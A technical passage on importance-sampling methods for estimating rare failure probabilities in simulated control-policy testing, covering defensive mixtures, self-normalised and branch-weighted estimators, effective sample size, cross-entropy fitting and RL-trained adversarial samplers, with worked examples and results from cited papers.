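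The computer-graphics chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* describes a class of unbiased estimators that includes the balance heuristic. Each proposal has a weighting function, and these functions must add up to 1 at every x that contributes to the quantity being estimated. A proposal's function must also be zero wherever that proposal can't produce x. The balance heuristic makes each function proportional to nₖqₖ(x). According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), drawing a fixed number of runs from each part of a mixture leads to the same formula. The tester has to compute the density of every run under every proposal. This is easy for trees with non-overlapping boxes because each run follows one path through each tree.

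The balance heuristic is unbiased when the tester fixes the proposals beforehand, but it can be biased when one proposal depends on runs from another. Suppose there are two runs, and the first again has glitches half the time. If the first run is harmless, the second uses the same proposal. If the first run fails, the second repeats its route half the time and otherwise uses the first proposal. Weighting each run by its own density gives an unbiased estimate, but pooling the two runs with the balance heuristic gives 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ on average, which is 25% too low. This happens because a failure in the first run makes the second proposal favour the same route, which increases the density in the denominator of the first run's weight.

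Delyon and Portier discuss a related scheme that divides by the average of all the proposals used so far. This reduces extreme weights, but the martingale argument no longer applies, so they leave it out of their analysis. A tester who wants to combine trees can grow them all, freeze them, and then draw new runs from each.

### Keeping a share of nominal runs

A tester can't check the support condition by looking at a tree, since the failures that the tree can't reach are the ones nobody has found. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, guards against this with a defensive mixture. With a nominal share a, the proposal becomes

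q_a(x) = a p(x) + (1 − a) q(x)

Since (1 − a)q(x) can't be negative, q_a(x) is at least a p(x), and therefore

w(x) = p(x)/q_a(x) ≤ 1/a

With a = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, and every failure that can happen under p can happen under the mixture. For the frozen tree, q/p is the product of the ratios r/P along the path, so the weight is

w = 1 / (a + (1 − a) ∏ r/P)

This formula applies to every run, including those from the nominal share. If the tester instead weighted nominal runs by 1 and tree runs by p/q, the tree runs would still contribute nothing for the failures they can't reach, and the estimate would be too low.

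The bound also limits how many extra runs a bad tree can require. The average of w²F under the mixture equals the average of wF under p, which is at most μ/a. So the estimate needs at most about 1/a times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo, or ten times as many for a = 0.1. This guarantee is weak when plain Monte Carlo already needs millions of runs. If the estimate relies on the nominal share to find a failure mode, it will usually miss that mode. With a perfect tree, a 10% nominal share raises the number of runs needed for a 10% error from one to about 11.

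The sampler has to choose between p and q once for the whole run. If it chooses at every time step instead, the bound of 1/a applies to each step's weight, and these bounds multiply. For the 200 steps of the F-16 simulation and a = 0.1, the bound on the whole weight would be 10²⁰⁰.

*Safe and adaptive importance sampling* (2019) keeps updating its proposal, a defensive mixture of a density estimate built from earlier draws and a fixed, heavy-tailed distribution, which gives large values more probability than a Gaussian does. The proofs again use a martingale. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) uses importance sampling only in a region where the weights stay below a chosen threshold. It reports much better results than a defensive mixture on its own numerical examples.

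### Weights that add up to one

The ordinary estimate divides the weighted failures by the number of runs. The self-normalised estimate divides them by the sum of the weights:

μ̂ = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

Any constant factor in p cancels, so this version works even if the tester knows p only up to a constant. It is biased for any finite number of runs because it is a ratio of two random quantities. But it is consistent (it approaches μ as the number of runs grows) if q covers everything that can happen under p, including the harmless runs.

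The zero-variance proposal doesn't meet that requirement. All its runs fail and have the weight μ, so the self-normalised estimate is Nμ/(Nμ) = 1, which would mean that the policy always fails.

According to Delyon and Portier, the best proposal for the self-normalised estimate is proportional to p(x)|F(x) − μ|. This gives p(x)(1 − μ) for a failing x and p(x)μ for a harmless one. Each group sums to μ(1 − μ), so half of the runs should be harmless. Even with this proposal, reaching a 10% error takes about 400 runs, while the ordinary estimate needs one run from its own best proposal.

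Delyon and Portier nevertheless recommend normalising even when p is fully known, because it seems to improve results substantially. Their advice covers averages in general and makes more sense for an expected cost to which every run contributes. If the cost of every run rises by 100, the self-normalised estimate rises by exactly 100, whereas the ordinary estimate rises by 100 times the sample's mean weight, which may be well above or below 1. For failure probabilities, testers usually specify p themselves, so they have little reason to give up the ordinary weights.

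### Runs that split

Splitting a promising run into copies, as Kim and colleagues do, distorts the count of failures even if all the noise comes from p. Suppose a tester makes a million nominal runs of the three-reading example and splits each run into ten after a glitch at reading 1. The expected results are:

| Reading 1 | Original runs | Continuations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
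| Clean | 990,000 | 990,000 | 99 |

Dividing all the failures by all the continuations gives about 10⁻³, which is five times too high. If each of the ten copies counts as a tenth of a run, the total is 1,000/10 + 99 = 199 failures in a million runs, which is correct.

In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) extend this correction to trees of any shape. They use tree search to train policies rather than to test them. At each branch point, the children get nonnegative weights α that sum to 1, and the weight W of a path is the product of its α values. They prove that a sum over the tree, weighted by W, has the same average as the same sum over a single unbranched run (the Branch Aggregation Lemma). The proof works backwards from the ends of the runs. Each child's continuation has the correct average, so any weighted average of the children does too, as long as the weights don't depend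 on how the continuations turn out.

The number of children and their weights may therefore depend on anything up to the branch point, but on nothing after it. The splitting levels of Kim and colleagues can satisfy this condition, because a run splits when it reaches a level, before the outcomes of its copies are known. If the noise is drawn from a proposal distribution instead of p, the tester multiplies W by the path's importance weight.

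Lu and colleagues tested the branch weights on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 16,384 training problems. They compared the training gradient (the direction in which training would change the model) from answers branched at their midpoints with a reference gradient from 32 independent batches of unbranched answers. With no extra branches, the relative deviation was 0.125, which partly reflects the limited sample size. With 15 extra branches, it rose to 0.488 when every branch counted fully, but stayed between 0.122 and 0.126 with the branch weights.

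That rise comes from counting copies without weights at predetermined branch points. Adaptive search chooses where to branch after seeing how earlier runs ended, which causes a different bias that branch weights don't remove. Suppose a tester makes one nominal run and starts a second from the beginning only if the first was harmless. A single run gets a weight of 1, and two runs get ½ each. If the failure probability is μ, the average estimate is μ + (1 − μ)μ/2, or about 1.5μ. If the tester instead makes a second run only after a failure, the average is about 0.5μ. Both estimates are biased even though the weights add up to 1, because the first run's outcome determines whether there is a second.

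In an experiment that gave each method the same number of branches, Lu and colleagues found that adaptive search reached more correct answers than fixed branching, but also increased bias by what they call a modest amount. They derive an upper bound on that bias, which depends on how much weight the extra branches take from the original run. A single extra branch can take up to half. For a failure score of 0 or 1, the same reasoning allows the estimate to shift by up to 0.5. A shift that is modest for a training gradient could therefore be thousands of times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

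### Reusing samples after a change

Search spends many runs on branches that it later modifies. Lev-Yehudi, Novitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs*, keep those runs by reweighting them. Their planner improves a robot's action in small steps. After each step, the next states stored below the action still come from an older version of it. The multiple-importance-sampling tree records which action a_old produced each next state s′ and estimates the future value of the new action a as

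V̂(s, a) = Σ ω(s′) V̂(s′) · p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a_old)

The functions ω combine states from different old actions, as in multiple importance sampling. If a stored state is twice as likely under the new action as under the old one, its value gets twice the weight, and the planner doesn't have to simulate the subtree below it again.

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove that these estimates are unbiased for a given tree structure. The proof doesn't cover the bias that arises when the search uses the results to choose the structure. In practice they use self-normalised weights, which are faster to update but make the estimates biased. They note that the consistency of these estimates remains unproven.

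For failure search, the action in the formula would become the noise value on a branch. The method then needs some other source of randomness in the next state. If the noise alone determines the next state, changing its value from 2 metres to 2.1 generally leads to a state that the old value could not have produced, and the ratio is undefined. The tester also needs the probability density of the next state, which a black-box simulator doesn't supply.

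A tester with runs from a frozen tree can reuse them in a simpler way, to estimate the policy's failure probability with a new sensor. If the new sensor's noise has distribution p′, weighting each stored run by p′/q gives the estimate without new simulations. This works only if the policy and the physics are unchanged and q gives nonzero probability to every failure possible under p′.

### Exact sums and pruned paths

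When the noise takes only a few values and determines the outcome, the tester can also use the search runs themselves without any sampling density. Let E be the set of noise sequences that the search has evaluated. The contribution of E to the failure probability is an ordinary sum, and only the remainder needs sampling:

μ̂ = Σ_{x in E} p(x)F(x) + (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ)·1[xᵢ not in E]

The last factor is 1 if the run lies outside E and 0 otherwise. Each sequence in E counts once, however often the search visited it. The estimate is unbiased if the tester fixes E before drawing the N new runs and if q covers the failures outside E.

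Suppose the search has evaluated only the sequence with two glitches at the start, which contributes exactly 10⁻⁴ to μ. With a proposal that glitches half the time, estimating the rest takes about 173 runs for a 10% error in μ, compared with 199 without the exact sum. If the sampler also avoids that sequence, about 124 runs are enough. The saving is limited because the remaining route has the larger weights.

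The evaluated sequences also bound the failure probability μ without any statistics. It is at least the total nominal probability of the failures in E, and at most that total plus the nominal probability of everything outside E. If the search has evaluated every run except the second route and the harmless sequence glitch, clean, glitch, μ must lie between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.98 × 10⁻⁴. For continuous noise, computing the exact sum would require boxes in which every noise value leads to the same outcome, and a few simulations can't establish that for a neural network.

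Pruning leaves out the remainder altogether. Ragi and Mittelmann (2020), in *Random-Sampling Monte-Carlo Tree Search Methods for Cost Approximation in Long-Horizon Optimal Control*, estimate the expected cost of a plan from a tree of sampled noise paths. To stop the tree from growing exponentially, they keep only the M most likely paths at each time step and rescale their weights. They reason that more likely paths contribute more to the expected cost.

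This reasoning does not hold for rare failures. The four most likely paths in the three-reading example are all harmless, so keeping only those four gives an estimate of zero, even though they account for 99.97% of the nominal probability. Keeping a fifth path adds the first that leads to failure and gives about 10⁻⁴, half the true value. Ragi and Mittelmann prove convergence only for the versions without pruning and expect pruning to make the results worse.

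Even without pruning, the paper's weighted average can converge to the wrong value. The paths are already drawn from the nominal distribution p, so weighting them by their likelihood counts p twice. For Gaussian noise, this has the same effect as halving the variance. If the cost is the square of the noise, the estimate converges to half the correct value, which contradicts the paper's convergence claim. The unweighted average of the same samples converges to the correct value.

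A tester who needs a smaller tree can prune at random instead. If the tester keeps an unlikely path with probability s, and multiplies its weight by 1/s if it is kept, the average estimate does not change.

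## When is a correctly weighted estimate still far off?

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all the batches of runs a tester might make, but the tester makes only one. If the average depends on a run that almost never appears in a batch, nearly every batch gives the wrong estimate.

### The missed route

Suppose that a search on the three-reading policy found only the route with glitches at readings 1 and 2, and missed the one with a clean reading followed by two glitches. As before, sampling from the frozen tree alone then gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about half the true 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. As a precaution, the tester draws 10% of the runs from p, which caps every weight at 10:

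| Run | Probability under p | Probability under the mixture | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitches at readings 1 and 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.90001 | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Clean, glitch, glitch | 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| No failure | 0.9998 | 0.09998 | 10, with a score of 0 |

Multiplying probability by weight in the two failing rows and adding the results gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁴, the true value, so the estimate is unbiased. But the probability that a batch of 1,000 runs contains the missed route is only 1 − (1 − 0.99 × 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. In the other 99% of batches, about 900 runs fail with a weight of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimate is again about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, half the true value. When a batch does contain the missed route, that one run adds 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true value.

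The average squared score is 0.90001 × (1.11 × 10⁻⁴)² + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ × 10² ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the missed route. For plain Monte Carlo it is 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. The variance is therefore about five times as large, and reaching a 10% error takes 2.5 million runs instead of 500,000.

The tester cannot detect this problem from the reported standard error, which comes from the same batch as the estimate. A typical batch has 900 scores of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ and 100 zeros. Their standard deviation is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the standard error over 1,000 runs is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵/√1,000, or about 10⁻⁶. The tester reports (1.00 ± 0.01) × 10⁻⁴, an apparent error of 1%. The real standard error is √(9.9 × 10⁻⁴/1,000) ≈ 10⁻³, more than 900 times larger. With 10,000 runs, the reported error falls to 0.3%, but 90% of batches still miss the route.

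Some testers also check that the weights of all runs, including harmless ones, average 1. This batch passes because its 100 nominal runs each have a weight of 10.

### Weights over a long run

Weights can become very unequal if the proposal misses a failure mode. This can also happen in long runs, even if the proposal covers every failure, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio p/q per step. Under q, each ratio averages 1, but its square averages more than 1 wherever q differs from p. If the steps are independent, the average squares multiply, so an average square of 1.1 per step gives an average squared weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, after 100 steps.

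Even a small change to the noise can make the weights very uneven. If p is Gaussian and q shifts its mean by δ standard deviations, the average squared ratio is e^(δ²), which is 1.1 for a shift of 0.31. After 100 such steps, the weights still average 1, but half are below 0.009 and only about 6% are above 1. A few runs therefore dominate the total. If the tester shifted all 1,200 of the F-16's noise values by this amount, the average squared weight would be about 5 × 10⁴⁹.

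The ideal proposal also alters the noise at many steps, yet all its weights equal μ. Its ratios are not independent, because the ratio is small at a step that raises the chance of failure and large at one that lowers it. The average squared weight grows because of changes that have little to do with whether the run fails. This is a reason to let a frozen tree branch at only a few steps and leave the noise nominal elsewhere, where the ratio is exactly 1. Ten branching steps with an average squared ratio of 1.1 multiply the average squared weight by only 2.6.

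### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how unequal the weights are is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N if all N weights are the same and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. With an average weight of 1 and an average squared weight of 14,000, 100,000 runs are worth about seven equally weighted ones. The value computed from an actual batch would usually be higher, because the batch is unlikely to contain the largest weights.

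For a failure probability, the tester should use the weighted scores wF in the effective sample size formula, so that harmless runs don't count. A typical batch in the missed-route example misses half the failure probability. Its 900 failing runs still all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 900, the highest possible value for 900 failures. If one run takes the missed route, the batch contains evidence of the other half, but the effective sample size drops to 1.02.

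A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is not evidence that the proposal covers every failure mode. The Inference Trees variant that found only two or three of 24 modes had a very high effective sample size.

### How many runs a mismatch costs

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a more general result in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018). The required number of runs is roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal q. For failure estimation, the target is the zero-variance proposal q*, so D is the average of log(q*/q) over failures as they occur in normal operation. This holds if log(q*/q) stays close to its average.

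The reason is that a typical failure is about eᴰ times less likely under q than under q*, so the tester needs about eᴰ draws before such failures appear in the right proportion. A bound from the same work, which Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues use in their own proof, shows why somewhat more than that is enough. For failure estimation it says that, for any cut-off v above 1, the average relative error after n runs is at most

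√(v/n) + 2√(share of failures with q*/q above v)

If almost no failure has a ratio above v, the second term is negligible and n = 100v gives an error of about 10%.

Plain Monte Carlo fits the rule. Every failure has the ratio q*/p = 1/μ, so D = ln(1/μ) and eᴰ = 1/μ, which is the number of runs needed to expect one failure. Long runs are hard under the rule because D adds up over the steps. A proposal that differs from the ideal by only 0.05 per step has D = 10 after 200 steps and needs about 22,000 runs.

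The proviso matters in the missed-route example, where q*/q is 0.56 for the route that the search found and about 50,000 for the one it missed. Both values are far from their average. D is 5.1, which suggests about 160 runs, but getting the error down to 10% takes 2.5 million. The tester also can't measure D reliably, because it is an average over all failures, including those that no search has found.

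### Fitted proposals that agree on the wrong answer

The cross-entropy method searches a family of distributions, often Gaussian mixtures, for the one that minimises an estimate of D. It refits the mixture at each of a series of thresholds, from easy to hard. The mixture can lose a failure mode during these refits, just as a tree can during its search.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested this on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, one of which becomes easy to overlook as the threshold z rises. They compared ICE, an improved version of the cross-entropy method, with their own method, Safe-ICE. They made 50 independent estimates with each method at each threshold and checked the estimates against 10⁸ plain Monte Carlo runs. ICE used three mixture components.

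| Threshold z | ICE, error of the mean | ICE, spread of the estimates | Safe-ICE, error of the mean | Safe-ICE, spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 61% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 15% |

As the problem gets harder, the ICE estimates move closer to one another and further from the truth. This is probably because only some fits find the third region at z = 3, and nearly all miss it at z = 4.5. Using six components instead of three increased the error at z = 4.5 to 31%.

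Safe-ICE adds a heavy-tailed distribution, which often produces values far from the centre. It draws all its early samples from this distribution, then gradually moves to an ordinary light-tailed mixture and drops redundant components. By the last round, almost every draw comes from the light-tailed part, so the heavy tail helps the search but doesn't protect the final estimate as a nominal share would. A region lost during the search is not recovered. Gao and Karniadakis also report that the heavy tail brings little benefit in high dimensions, where almost all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell about √d from the centre (d is the number of dimensions) and larger distances contain little of the failure probability. They tested the effect of dimension only up to d = 20.

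### Mixtures in high dimensions

Observation noise at every time step makes the number of dimensions much larger. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, simulated the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system with slowly drifting errors in the roll and pitch sensors. These errors and the random starting angles together have 202 dimensions. The aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling.

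A full covariance matrix in 202 dimensions has 20,503 free parameters for each mixture component. Each round of fitting used 10,000 samples and kept the 2,000 closest to failure, far too few to determine eight such matrices. Kruse and colleagues instead used a low-rank covariance, which lets the noise values vary together in only eight directions per component and adds independent noise of equal variance in every dimension. This leaves about 1,600 parameters per component. The table gives the mean relative error and its standard deviation over 50 trials with the cross-entropy method. The last column gives the standard error of plain Monte Carlo, 1/√(μN), where N is the total number of runs the low-rank method used.

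| Problem | Failure probability | Low-rank mixture | Full-rank mixture | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 60 dimensions | 9.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% ± 2.7% | −99.9% ± 0.2% | ± 19% |
| Oscillator, 200 dimensions | 9.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% ± 3.1% | −99.9% ± 0.0% | ± 19% |
| F-16, 202 dimensions | 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ | −49% ± 62% | −99.9% ± 0.0% | ± 15% |

The low-rank mixture gives a large improvement on the two mathematical test problems. But on the F-16 its estimate is about half the true value on average, and plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 runs would have been much more accurate. Plain Monte Carlo would no longer be practical at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, but this experiment gives no evidence that the mixture would do better at that probability.

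The full-rank mixtures produced failures, but only stalls, and the noise they drew was so improbable under p that the weights summed to almost zero. On average, the log-density of their samples was 37 lower than that of the low-rank samples, a factor of about 10¹⁶ in density. The estimates were again wrong even though they agreed with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.0%.

Kruse and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated sample nearby. A full-rank mixture had the highest coverage on the F-16, 0.89, but its relative error was −99.8%. They noticed from plots of the simulated flights that ground collisions were missing.

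### Finite variance is not accuracy

A Gaussian proposal can also fail because its tails are too thin. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* with a standard Gaussian value X and the event X > 4. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p²/q over the failures. If q is a Gaussian with variance σ², the integrand behaves like exp(−x² + x²/(2σ²)) for large x, which grows without limit if σ² is below ½. The Gaussian that minimises D has a variance of 0.047, so the estimate it produces has infinite variance.

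An estimate with infinite variance can still be close to the true value. In this example, 100,000 draws would usually all stay below 5.2, and larger values make up only about 0.3% of the failure probability, so the estimate would usually be slightly too low. In many dimensions, a sampling distribution with thin tails can miss much more of the failure probability.

Lorek and colleagues keep the covariance of every mixture component above half the nominal covariance, and prove that this makes the estimate's variance finite if the nominal noise is Gaussian. Their method first uses unweighted samples to move the mixture towards the failures through a series of easier thresholds, then refines it with weighted samples. A frozen tree whose boxes keep the nominal noise distribution doesn't need this constraint, because its weights can't exceed the largest product of the ratios P/r.

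Lorek and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of seven problems, with 100,000 samples per run, and counted a run as failed if its estimate was zero or not finite. The unconstrained first-stage mixture failed in 99 of 140 runs and the constrained one in none. An estimate of half the true value would count as a success, so these counts don't show whether the constraint prevents missed failure modes. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss modes and that a finite variance may still be large.

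They also compare the constraint with a 10% nominal share on a problem with two failure regions and a failure probability of 4.79 × 10⁻⁶. The estimates had a spread of 7.5% with the nominal share, 1.8% with the constraint, and 0.7% when the constrained fit also began with the search through easier thresholds. The nominal share only widens the spread when the search has found every region, but in the missed-route example it is the only reason the estimate is unbiased.

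One of the seven problems applies 62 random disturbances to the parameters of ResNet-18, a neural network that classifies images. The constrained estimates had a spread of only 0.7% but were about 5% away from the reference value of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the reference comes from the 50 million plain runs that the paper generally uses, its standard error is about 2%. The best baseline was off by a similar amount, so either the methods share a bias or the reference is wrong.

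### Guarantees for an imperfect proposal

In the error bound of Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues, more weighted runs reduce the sampling error but not the separate term for the mismatch between the proposal and its target. They also prove that, for proposals built by kernel density estimation, no single bound that shrinks as 1/√n can hold for all targets, because for every n there is a target on which the average error exceeds the same fixed constant.

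That target may change with n. For example, suppose a tree takes the missed route with probability 10⁻⁹. The estimate is unbiased, but a million runs will almost always give 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Many billions of runs would correct it, but if the tree took the route with probability 10⁻¹⁵, that many runs would almost always miss it too.

With a defensive mixture, the whole error bound shrinks as 1/√n again, but the variance still depends on the proposal's error divided by the defensive share. Improving the proposal is slow when the noise has many dimensions. With kernel density estimates and no defensive share, the proposal's term shrinks as N^(−1/(d + 4)), where N is the number of samples used to build the proposal and d is the number of noise dimensions. For the six noise values of a single F-16 time step, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many samples.

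A tester who needs a guarantee from one batch can use a bound from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They adapt the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far an average can lie from its true value using the measured variance and the largest possible score. With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7 W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

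Here V̂ is the measured variance of the weighted scores, and W is the largest possible weight, which is 10 for a nominal share of 10%. (This is the form at the end of the proof. The brackets in the theorem's statement differ.)

In a typical batch of the missed-route example, with 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the first two terms add up to about 10⁻⁴ and the third is 0.086. The tester can therefore claim only that the failure probability is below 8.6%. This bound is correct, but it is more than 400 times the actual probability. The third term keeps the bound valid by allowing for a maximum-weight run that the batch happened not to contain.

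This protection makes the bound poorly suited to very rare failures. At 95% confidence the third term is about 8.6W/N, and W is never below 1. By comparison, N runs of plain Monte Carlo without a failure give a bound of 3/N. To show that μ is below 10⁻⁶, the weighted method would need at least 8.6 million runs, or at least 86 million with a 10% nominal share. The bound is more useful when plain Monte Carlo would produce many failures and the tester wants a bound close to the true rate.

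Both experiments in the paper are of this kind, and they vary the starting state rather than the sensor noise. In a braking scenario with a collision probability of 0.00845, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain testing. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138 with weights and 0.0143 without.

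### Checks to report

Since no statistic from a single weighted batch can reveal a missing failure mode, the tester needs evidence from outside the batch. One way to get it is to repeat the whole search from new random seeds. If each search has a 30% chance of finding a certain mode, ten searches all miss it only 3% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they all miss it 90% of the time. The searches should therefore also use different scores and exploration settings, so that they are less likely to miss the same modes.

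Comparing the failures found by different searches is better than comparing only their final estimates, which would not have exposed the error of ICE at z = 4.5. This means computing the probability density of every failure found by one search under the proposals built from the others, which needs no new simulations. In the three-reading example, if another search found even one failure by the route clean, glitch, glitch, this check would show that the tree can't produce it.

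The tester can compare the procedure with plain Monte Carlo by lowering the cost threshold until about one run in 1,000 counts as a failure. At that rate, 100,000 plain runs estimate the failure rate to within about 10%. The tester then repeats the whole procedure, including the search, at the lower threshold and compares the two estimates. The plain runs also show how often each failure mode occurs without influence from the search.

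This test should cover several thresholds to check whether the error grows as failures become rarer. The mean ICE estimate was off by only 2.4% at z = 3 but by 24% at z = 4.5. Some failure modes may also exist only at the milder threshold, or contribute much less at the real one.

The report should state the total number of runs, including those used for searching, and the number of failing runs for each mode. It should also give the largest share of the estimate that comes from a single run, which is 99% in the rare batch that contains the missed route.

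Finally, the tester should count the failures in the nominal share separately. With a 10% share, a batch of a million runs contains about 100,000 nominal runs, about ten of which should take the missed route. A batch of 1,000 contains only about 100 nominal runs, and if none of them fail, the tester can conclude only that the failure probability is below about 3%.

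## How do samplers trained by reinforcement learning estimate failure rates without a tree?

A neural network can replace the frozen tree. At each time step, it takes the simulation's state as input and outputs a distribution for the next noise value, which the tester then samples. Similar states produce similar outputs, so what the network learns in one run carries over to others.

Reinforcement learning already produces networks of this kind. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second policy learns by trial and error to choose disturbances that make the tested policy fail. This attacker can serve as a proposal if it outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, because the tester can then compute the density of every draw and multiply the ratios p/q as before. An attacker that always picks the same disturbance in a given state can't be used this way, because it can't produce most of the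 possible failures.

Training must also encourage the attacker to stay close to the nominal distribution. If it is rewarded only for damage, it learns to use enormous errors. Those runs have importance weights close to zero, and the moderate errors that cause most failures in normal operation rarely appear in the sample.

### What a penalty on KL produces

Suppose that the attacker maximises the expected cost minus a charge for leaving p:

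J(q) = E_q[C(τ)] − L · KL(q ‖ p)

The constant L weights the penalty on KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over the attacker's own runs. Because log(q/p) is a sum over time steps, the attacker can be given a penalty of L · log[q(x | h)/p(x | h)] at each step. Adaptive stress testing rewards log p(x | h) but has no −log q term, so its score does not favour spreading the attack over several failures.

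To find the best q, define the tilted distribution

q_L(τ) = p(τ) exp(C(τ)/L) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(C(τ)/L)]

Taking logarithms gives C(τ) = L log(q_L/p) + L log Z. Substituting this into J gives

J(q) = L log Z − L · KL(q ‖ q_L)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals q_L. The best attacker therefore samples in proportion to p(τ)exp(C(τ)/L). Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, derive the same tilted form by minimizing KL divergence from p among all distributions whose average score reaches a given level.

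In the three-reading example, suppose the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With L = 1, the fraction of runs that fail rises only from 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, and estimating the failure rate with 10% error takes about 185,000 runs. With L = 0.117, half the runs fail, and about 100 runs are enough for the same error. As L approaches zero, q_L approaches the zero-variance proposal. That limit is hard to learn with a network, because the reward then far outweighs the penalty and the attacker can keep repeating the first failure it finds.

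A graded cost distorts the mix of failures. Suppose again that the first route costs 9 and the second costs 1. With L = 1, the tilted distribution takes the first route in 45% of runs and the second in about one run in 6,700, so estimating μ takes about 166,000 runs. The exponential weights severe failures far more heavily than is needed even to estimate the expected cost. For estimating μ, it is better to train on a score that is the same for every failure.

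The penalty also works badly when some randomness is outside the tester's control. The best attacker then samples in proportion to p(x)exp(f(x)/L), where f(x) is the failure probability of noise sequence x. In the earlier example, sequence A always fails, sequence B fails 1% of the time, and each contributes half of μ. With L = 0.1, exp(f(x)/L) is about 22,000 for A and 1.1 for B. Reaching a 10% error takes about 2.8 million runs, compared with 2,925 under the square-root rule. No choice of L solves this, because the attacker never samples B more than about 6% more often than it occurs under p.

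### Two directions of KL

The attacker's shortfall is L · KL(q ‖ q_L), where the KL term, often called the reverse KL, averages over the attacker's own runs. The forward KL, KL(q* ‖ q), averages over failures as they occur in normal operation. This is the quantity D, which roughly determines the number of runs needed.

The table compares them for a sampler that always produces a failure in the three-reading example and takes the second route in a given share of its runs. The ideal share is 0.4975.

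| Share of runs on the second route | Reverse KL(q ‖ q*) | Forward KL(q* ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4975 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.68 | 2.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 | 6.18 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

The reverse KL is hardly larger when the attacker never takes the second route than when it takes it once in a thousand runs. An attacker with a simple output distribution therefore tends to settle on one failure mode, where it can match the target closely. The forward KL, however, grows without limit as the attacker's probability of taking the second route approaches zero.

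The forward KL is harder to compute because it requires samples of the failures that the tester is looking for. In practice, an algorithm estimates it from the sampler's own weighted runs. If those runs contain no failures of a certain kind, the estimate doesn't penalize the sampler for missing them.

### Learning the failure probability as the run goes on

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, present a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE) that learns V, the probability of failure from each state onwards. After every step from state s to s′, it updates its estimate v:

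v(s) ← (1 − α) v(s) + α · [p(x | s)/q(x | s)] · [r + v(s′)]

Here r is 1 if the step ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and α is a small learning rate. In reinforcement learning, this update is called a temporal-difference update. APE then moves q(x | s) towards p(x | s)[r + v(s′)]/v(s), which is the ideal step-by-step rule with v in place of V. A minimum value for q keeps the ratio p/q from growing too large. Xu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, v converges to V and q converges to the zero-variance proposal.

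In a test of this version of APE, an adversary controlled a patch of lava on a small grid that the policy had learned to cross. The failure probability was about 4 × 10⁻³. APE's estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, while plain Monte Carlo took 19,306.

For continuous problems, they approximate v with a Gaussian process, a regression method that works with few data points. The proposal distribution is a normalising flow, a network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution whose density is known. In one test, a car turns left across a junction at constant speed and the adversary drives the other car. In the other, a hand-written program lands a spacecraft while the adversary disturbs its control commands. The table gives errors relative to the true rate over five repetitions.

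| Method | Junction (1.70 × 10⁻⁶), mean error | Junction, spread | Lander (1.30 × 10⁻³), mean error | Lander, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | +64% | 169% | −2% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method | −100% | 0% | −90% | 5% |
| Plain Monte Carlo | −100% | 0% | +6% | 32% |

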